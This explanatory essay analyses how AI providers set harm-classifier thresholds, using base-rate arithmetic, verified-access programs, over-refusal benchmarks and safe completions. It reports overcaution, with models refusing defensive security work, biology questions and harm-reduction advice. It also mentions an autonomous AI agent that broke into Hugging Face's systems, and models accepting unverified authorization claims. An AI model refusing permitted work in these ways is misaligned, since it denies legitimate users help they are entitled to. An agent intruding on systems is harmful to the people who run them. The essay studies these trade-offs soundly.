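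On live traffic, the 2025 system increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), had a refusal rate of 0.05% and gave strong protection during more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get around it. It judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. A classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. This screening and other changes cut computation to one-fortieth of that used by a baseline version that also judged answers in context.

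The figure of less than 5% for Fable 5 counts sessions, so it is not directly comparable with these rates. If a session contains 20 requests and blocks occur independently, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests. Fable 5's classifiers also cover far more subjects. A company can therefore have a more accurate classifier than before and still block more harmless requests, because it guards against more kinds of harm.

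Fable 5.1 uses a similar two-stage design for cybersecurity. Anthropic tested it against an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times per attempt and found it about as robust as Fable 5, even though it blocked much less defensive work. This is better evidence of an improved classifier than the August announcement gave, because it covers both kinds of error, but it isn't conclusive, since the rules had also changed.

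### Different boundaries for verified users

A classifier based only on text can't distinguish between two people who send the same words for different purposes. Anthropic notes that in cybersecurity, a legitimate attempt to break into a system differs from a criminal one in who is doing it and with whose permission. Checking who the user is can supply that information, which larger classifiers and more training data don't provide.

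Suppose a request has a 5% chance of being harmful when it comes from the general public, and that vetting reduces the odds of harm a hundredfold. The odds fall from 1 in 19 to 1 in 1,900, or a probability of about 0.05%. With a threshold of 1%, the system should block the request from the public and allow it from vetted users. If the score is based on the text alone, this threshold corresponds to a cutoff of 1% for the public and about 50% for vetted users. To calculate the second cutoff, the operator needs a score that is accurate as a probability, or at least needs to know how far the score overstates harm.

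Vetted experts may also be able to do more damage than other people. If a missed harm from one of them is ten times as bad, their cutoff on the same score falls from 50% to about 9%. This is still much looser than the public's 1%, and experts usually lose more from a false alarm, which would raise their cutoff again.

Anthropic runs two programs of this kind. The Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security teams access to models with looser cybersecurity safeguards, and the Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Both leave unrelated safeguards in place. The models they offer include Claude Mythos, the version of Fable for restricted use. This approach is coarser than setting a separate threshold for each user, but it is easier to explain and audit.

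Vetted access came more slowly than the public release. Anthropic promised a biology program at the June launch, but its *Expanding support for scientists* later reported that the company had just enrolled its first participants and that other biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus models. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists and security teams could apply for the newest version. In the months between, many honest researchers faced a threshold meant for anonymous users. Verification also leaves out people who can't easily prove a professional purpose, such as students and independent researchers, and it fails if someone steals or misuses a vetted account.

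### Google's published weighting

Google's researchers appear to start from the opposite concern. Kramár and colleagues describe choosing thresholds for Gemini's classifiers by giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. This sounds less cautious than Anthropic's approach, but they may still consider a missed harm at least as bad as a false alarm.

Their weights apply to error rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and missing it is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The expected cost per request is then about

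0.1 × the miss rate + 1 × the false positive rate.

The false positive rate gets ten times the weight of the miss rate, even though each missed harm counts 1,000 times as much as each false alarm. If a missed harm were a million times as bad as a false alarm, the miss rate would instead get 100 times the weight of the false positive rate. Google's weighting can therefore be right for common misuse and Anthropic's margin right for rare catastrophes under the same principle. If developers publish these weights and their estimate of how common harmful requests are, others can check whether the resulting threshold matches the harms it is meant to prevent.

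## What excess caution costs

The downside of a wider safety margin depends mostly on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 10 in a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of harmless requests. Per million requests, it blocks about 1,000 harmless ones and stops 9.5 harmful ones, or about 105 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped. If a lower threshold raises detection to 99% and the false positive rate to 1%, the classifier blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests and stops only 0.4 more harmful ones. That is about 22,500 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped.

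### When a wider margin is worth it

An operator should widen the margin only if a missed harm is more than 22,500 times as bad as a false alarm, because that is how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks for each additional harm it stops. For an operator who considers a missed harm 5,000 times as bad, stopping the last 0.4 harms causes more than four times as many false alarms per harm as the benefit justifies. This operator may miss the problem by looking only at the average, since the classifier blocks about 1,010 harmless requests for each harmful one at the lower threshold.

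In general, the number of extra needless blocks for each extra harm stopped is

(rise in false positive rate / rise in detection rate) × (harmless requests / harmful requests).

The same change of threshold can therefore be reasonable on one service and wasteful on another:

| Harmful requests per million | Needless blocks per harm stopped, narrow margin | Extra needless blocks per extra harm stopped |
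|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 22,500 |
| 100 | 11 | 2,250 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 225 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 22 |

An operator who knows the base rate only to within a factor of ten knows the price of caution no better than that.

The wider margin is more valuable when attackers are persistent. Suppose 10 attackers in every million requests each try 10 wordings, and the classifier's misses are independent. About four attackers get through the narrow margin at least once, and about one gets through the wide margin. The wide margin then adds about 2,900 needless blocks for each additional attacker it stops, an eighth of the original figure. Honest users can rephrase too, so a false alarm does less harm to those who have the time.

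### How researchers measure over-refusal

Tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The best-known collections are XSTest, from 2023, and OR-Bench, from 2024. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used both and had a language model label each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Its over-refusal rate was the share of prompts that got either kind of refusal.

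Tests that use only ordinary prompts can miss needless refusals. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two existing jailbreak defenses caused refusals on less than 1% of ordinary science, math and programming tasks, but raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models in August 2026 and found that the classic over-refusal collections, which present each prompt without context, were close to saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same problem with the company's older safety tests, which it now supplements with difficult conversations modeled on real use. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is also more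 helpful on legitimate ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without the safety instructions from its chat app. The instructions raised refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%, and cut harmful responses to harmful requests from 5.3% to 0.5%. If 1% of real requests on these subjects are harmful, the instructions cause about seven needless refusals for each harmful response they prevent. If only 10 in a million are harmful, they cause about 7,000.

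These figures leave out the classifiers that screen requests in production, so they are little evidence of what users of the whole system experience. For Fable 5, the over-refusal rate without the classifiers was at most 0.59%. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the launch version fall back to a weaker model on about 8% of the company's tasks, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

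### What a refusal rate leaves out

Suppose two systems each wrongly refuse 100 of 100,000 harmless requests. One refuses only requests for tasteless jokes. The other refuses 90 such requests and 10 from people who have just mixed two cleaning products and want to know what to do. If each emergency answer is worth 1,000 times as much as each joke, the second system does about 100 times as much damage at the same refusal rate.

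Refusals also differ in how much they withhold. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step scale. It runs from a full answer, through partial help and a plain refusal, to a shutdown in which the model scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests.

*UpSafe°C* (2025) shows that combining full and partial refusals into one rate can hide differences between models. On hard but harmless OR-Bench prompts, a model with standard fine-tuning fully or partly refused 40.9% of the time, compared with 39.8% for a model trained with the paper's own method. But the first model fully refused 39.9% of the prompts, while the second fully refused only 30.1% and more often gave a partial answer. The median partial answer had 2,227 characters, compared with 48 for a full refusal, though the paper cautions that length doesn't prove usefulness.

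A better measure would be how much worse users do because of the block. Vals AI came close to this by publishing two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the weaker fallback model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The gap between them shows how much of the loss the fallback recovers. Measuring the remaining loss would require the score without any blocking.

### Who bears the cost

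The most widespread harm from excess caution is that models withhold help. The original model fully refused 26% of those harmless OR-Bench prompts, so standard fine-tuning made it refuse another 14%. In real use, this mainly affects people whose work resembles wrongdoing.

The best evidence comes from computer security. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analyzed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three language models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but the rates varied widely by task:

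| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Researchers at the AI data company Scale AI found that models from 2024 refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Their automatic method also counted vague answers as refusals. The exact rates may not hold for current models, but the pattern matches the heavy blocking of cybersecurity questions that Vals AI found in 2026.

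When safeguards block legitimate work, some users switch to tools with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems in July. Staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it has an interest in this story, but it wrote that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

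In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that safeguards slow defenders down while attackers pick models that don't refuse, and says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its own account, and says that AI let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Whether or not switching caused a delay, Bianco's advice that security teams track how often their models refuse and have a replacement ready is sensible.

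Blocking prevents less harm when attackers also switch providers. If half of the attackers stopped by the wider margin get equally good help elsewhere, the number of needless blocks per harm prevented doubles from 22,500 to 45,000. The original provider can also no longer monitor the attackers who leave.

The evidence about patients is less direct. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 refused at most 0.45% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm and none about eating disorders, again without the production classifiers. Overcaution can also come from how responses are graded. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many responses of this kind because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Training a model to avoid every flagged response could make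 it withhold advice that protects people who will inject anyway. Refusal rates don't show how often that happens or whether anyone is hurt.

### Irreversible harms and reversible refusals

People who favor a wide margin reply that a catastrophe can't be undone, but a company can loosen a rule that blocks too much. Anthropic did this when it narrowed Fable 5's biology blocks two months after launch.

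Some people do attempt serious misuse. In *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Engadget reporter Ian Carlos Campbell (2026) describes misuse cases that Anthropic published in September. These cases weaken Bianco's claim that attackers face no penalty, since some people with dangerous aims evidently still use models with safeguards.

A small chance of disaster can justify a temporary block while the danger is studied. Suppose there is a 1% chance that allowing a new type of request leads to a disaster as bad as 10 million needless refusals, and a two-month study would settle whether the danger is real. The expected harm from allowing the requests is as bad as up to 100,000 needless refusals. A block would refuse 25,000 harmless requests a month, or 50,000 by the end of the study, so the operator should block them. But if nobody does the study, the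 total passes 100,000 after four months and keeps rising.

Relaxing an overcautious rule doesn't help people the system has already refused. If a security team loses two hours during an attack because of a refusal, some of the resulting damage may be permanent.

### Safe completions

Excess caution does less harm when the system can safely give part of the answer. Yuan and colleagues compare two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained to either comply or refuse, answered the neutral version in full and refused the blunter one. GPT-5, trained on what OpenAI calls safe completions, withheld the figures even from the neutral version. It instead pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers, but a licensed professional would still have to find the figures elsewhere.

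To isolate the effect of the training method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, judged answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illegal behavior:

| Models compared | Training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
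| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5's remaining mistakes were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These are OpenAI's tests of its own models, and they are weaker evidence about honest users than the table suggests. In a separate automated evaluation of the controlled pair, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless and dual-use ones. A bare refusal scored 1, so adding a safe alternative to a justified refusal was enough to raise the score. Some honest users may also have benefited, because the program that classified intent tended to label doubtful prompts as malicious.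 The safe-completion version was also slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the system refuses, so someone wrongly refused still doesn't get the answer. Under either approach, a partial answer changes the calculation at the start of this section. If it preserves 40% of the benefit, 22,500 needless blocks lose only as much benefit as 13,500 outright refusals.

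### Clarifying questions and information about users

Many wrongly refused prompts are ambiguous without more context, according to research summarized in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025). The system could ask for that context, but the answer helps only if honest users can give it more easily than attackers can fake it.

Suppose 5% of the people who send an ambiguous request mean harm, and 95% of the rest can explain their purpose convincingly. If 80% of the attackers can invent an equally convincing story, the chance that someone who gives a good explanation means harm is still 4.2%. If only 10% can, it falls to about 0.6%. Asking "Are you authorized?" is therefore nearly useless, because attackers can easily answer it convincingly. It is more useful to ask whether someone has already mixed two chemicals or wants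 to know which ones to keep apart, because the system can then give only the advice that person needs.

Models may also handle explanations badly. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of prompts that claimed authorization, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. Removing the claim lowered the rate to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because the researchers describe rephrasing prompts that the models had refused, and an inconsistent model will accept some of those on a second try. Anthropic found the opposite error in Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, which accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

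An operator can also adjust its caution to what it knows about a user. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose the flagged users send 1% of all requests but half of the harmful ones. Applying the wider margin only to them causes about 450 needless blocks for each additional harm stopped, compared with 22,500 when it applies to everyone. The burden then falls on honest people flagged by mistake, so the operator needs to check the flags as carefully as it checks the classifier.

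### Why an overcautious boundary may never be corrected

A bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A harm classifier has the same problem. If it allows a request, the rest of the conversation may reveal what the user wanted, but if it blocks the request, the conversation often ends there. Later evidence can therefore correct underestimates of harm, while overestimates tend to persist.

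Suppose 100 types of request each have a true 1% chance of harm, and the operator blocks anything scored above 1.2%. The classifier scores half of the types at 0.5% and the other half at 1.5%, so its scores are right on average. The operator allows the first half, observes the outcomes and corrects those scores to 1%. The operator blocks the second half, so there are no outcomes to correct those scores with. The average score is now 1.25%, and half of the types remain blocked although all of them should be allowed.

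Deliberate overestimation makes this worse. If the developer doubles every estimate, the system still allows the first half at first, because their doubled scores are 1%. Once the data corrects the estimates, the doubled scores rise to 2%, and the system blocks these types too. Pessimism about unfamiliar requests has a similar flaw. Its margin is supposed to shrink as data accumulates, but blocked requests stay unfamiliar. This is the reverse of the safety paradox, in which a safer system produces too few violations to learn from.

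Operators can get some of the missing evidence without answering dangerous requests. Reviewers can read a random sample of blocked requests. If they read 500 of one type and find none harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of blocked requests of that type are harmful, provided the text is enough to tell. Having a fallback model continue the conversation after a block also helps, because the user's later messages may reveal their purpose.

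To estimate how often Fable 5.1 blocks defensive coding, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, then checked how many Fable 5.1's classifiers would block. Using other models' sessions avoids the gap that Fable 5.1's blocks leave in its own traffic, but people may ask a stronger model for different things, and the sample leaves out those who gave up after earlier refusals.

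Labels are most useful near the boundary, where a small correction can change the decision. If one request in 1,000 falls in that region, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about 10, so reviewers should sample the region separately. When developers retrain the classifier, they have to give these examples less weight to match their share of real traffic. Otherwise, the classifier will learn that borderline requests are far more common than they are.

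For the most dangerous subjects, the text of a request may not show whether it is harmful, and answering it to find out would be reckless. Programs that answer such requests for vetted experts can provide some evidence, because the operator can see how the experts use the answers. But if those experts rarely cause harm, that may only show that the vetting works, and the operator still won't know how risky the same request is from an unvetted user.
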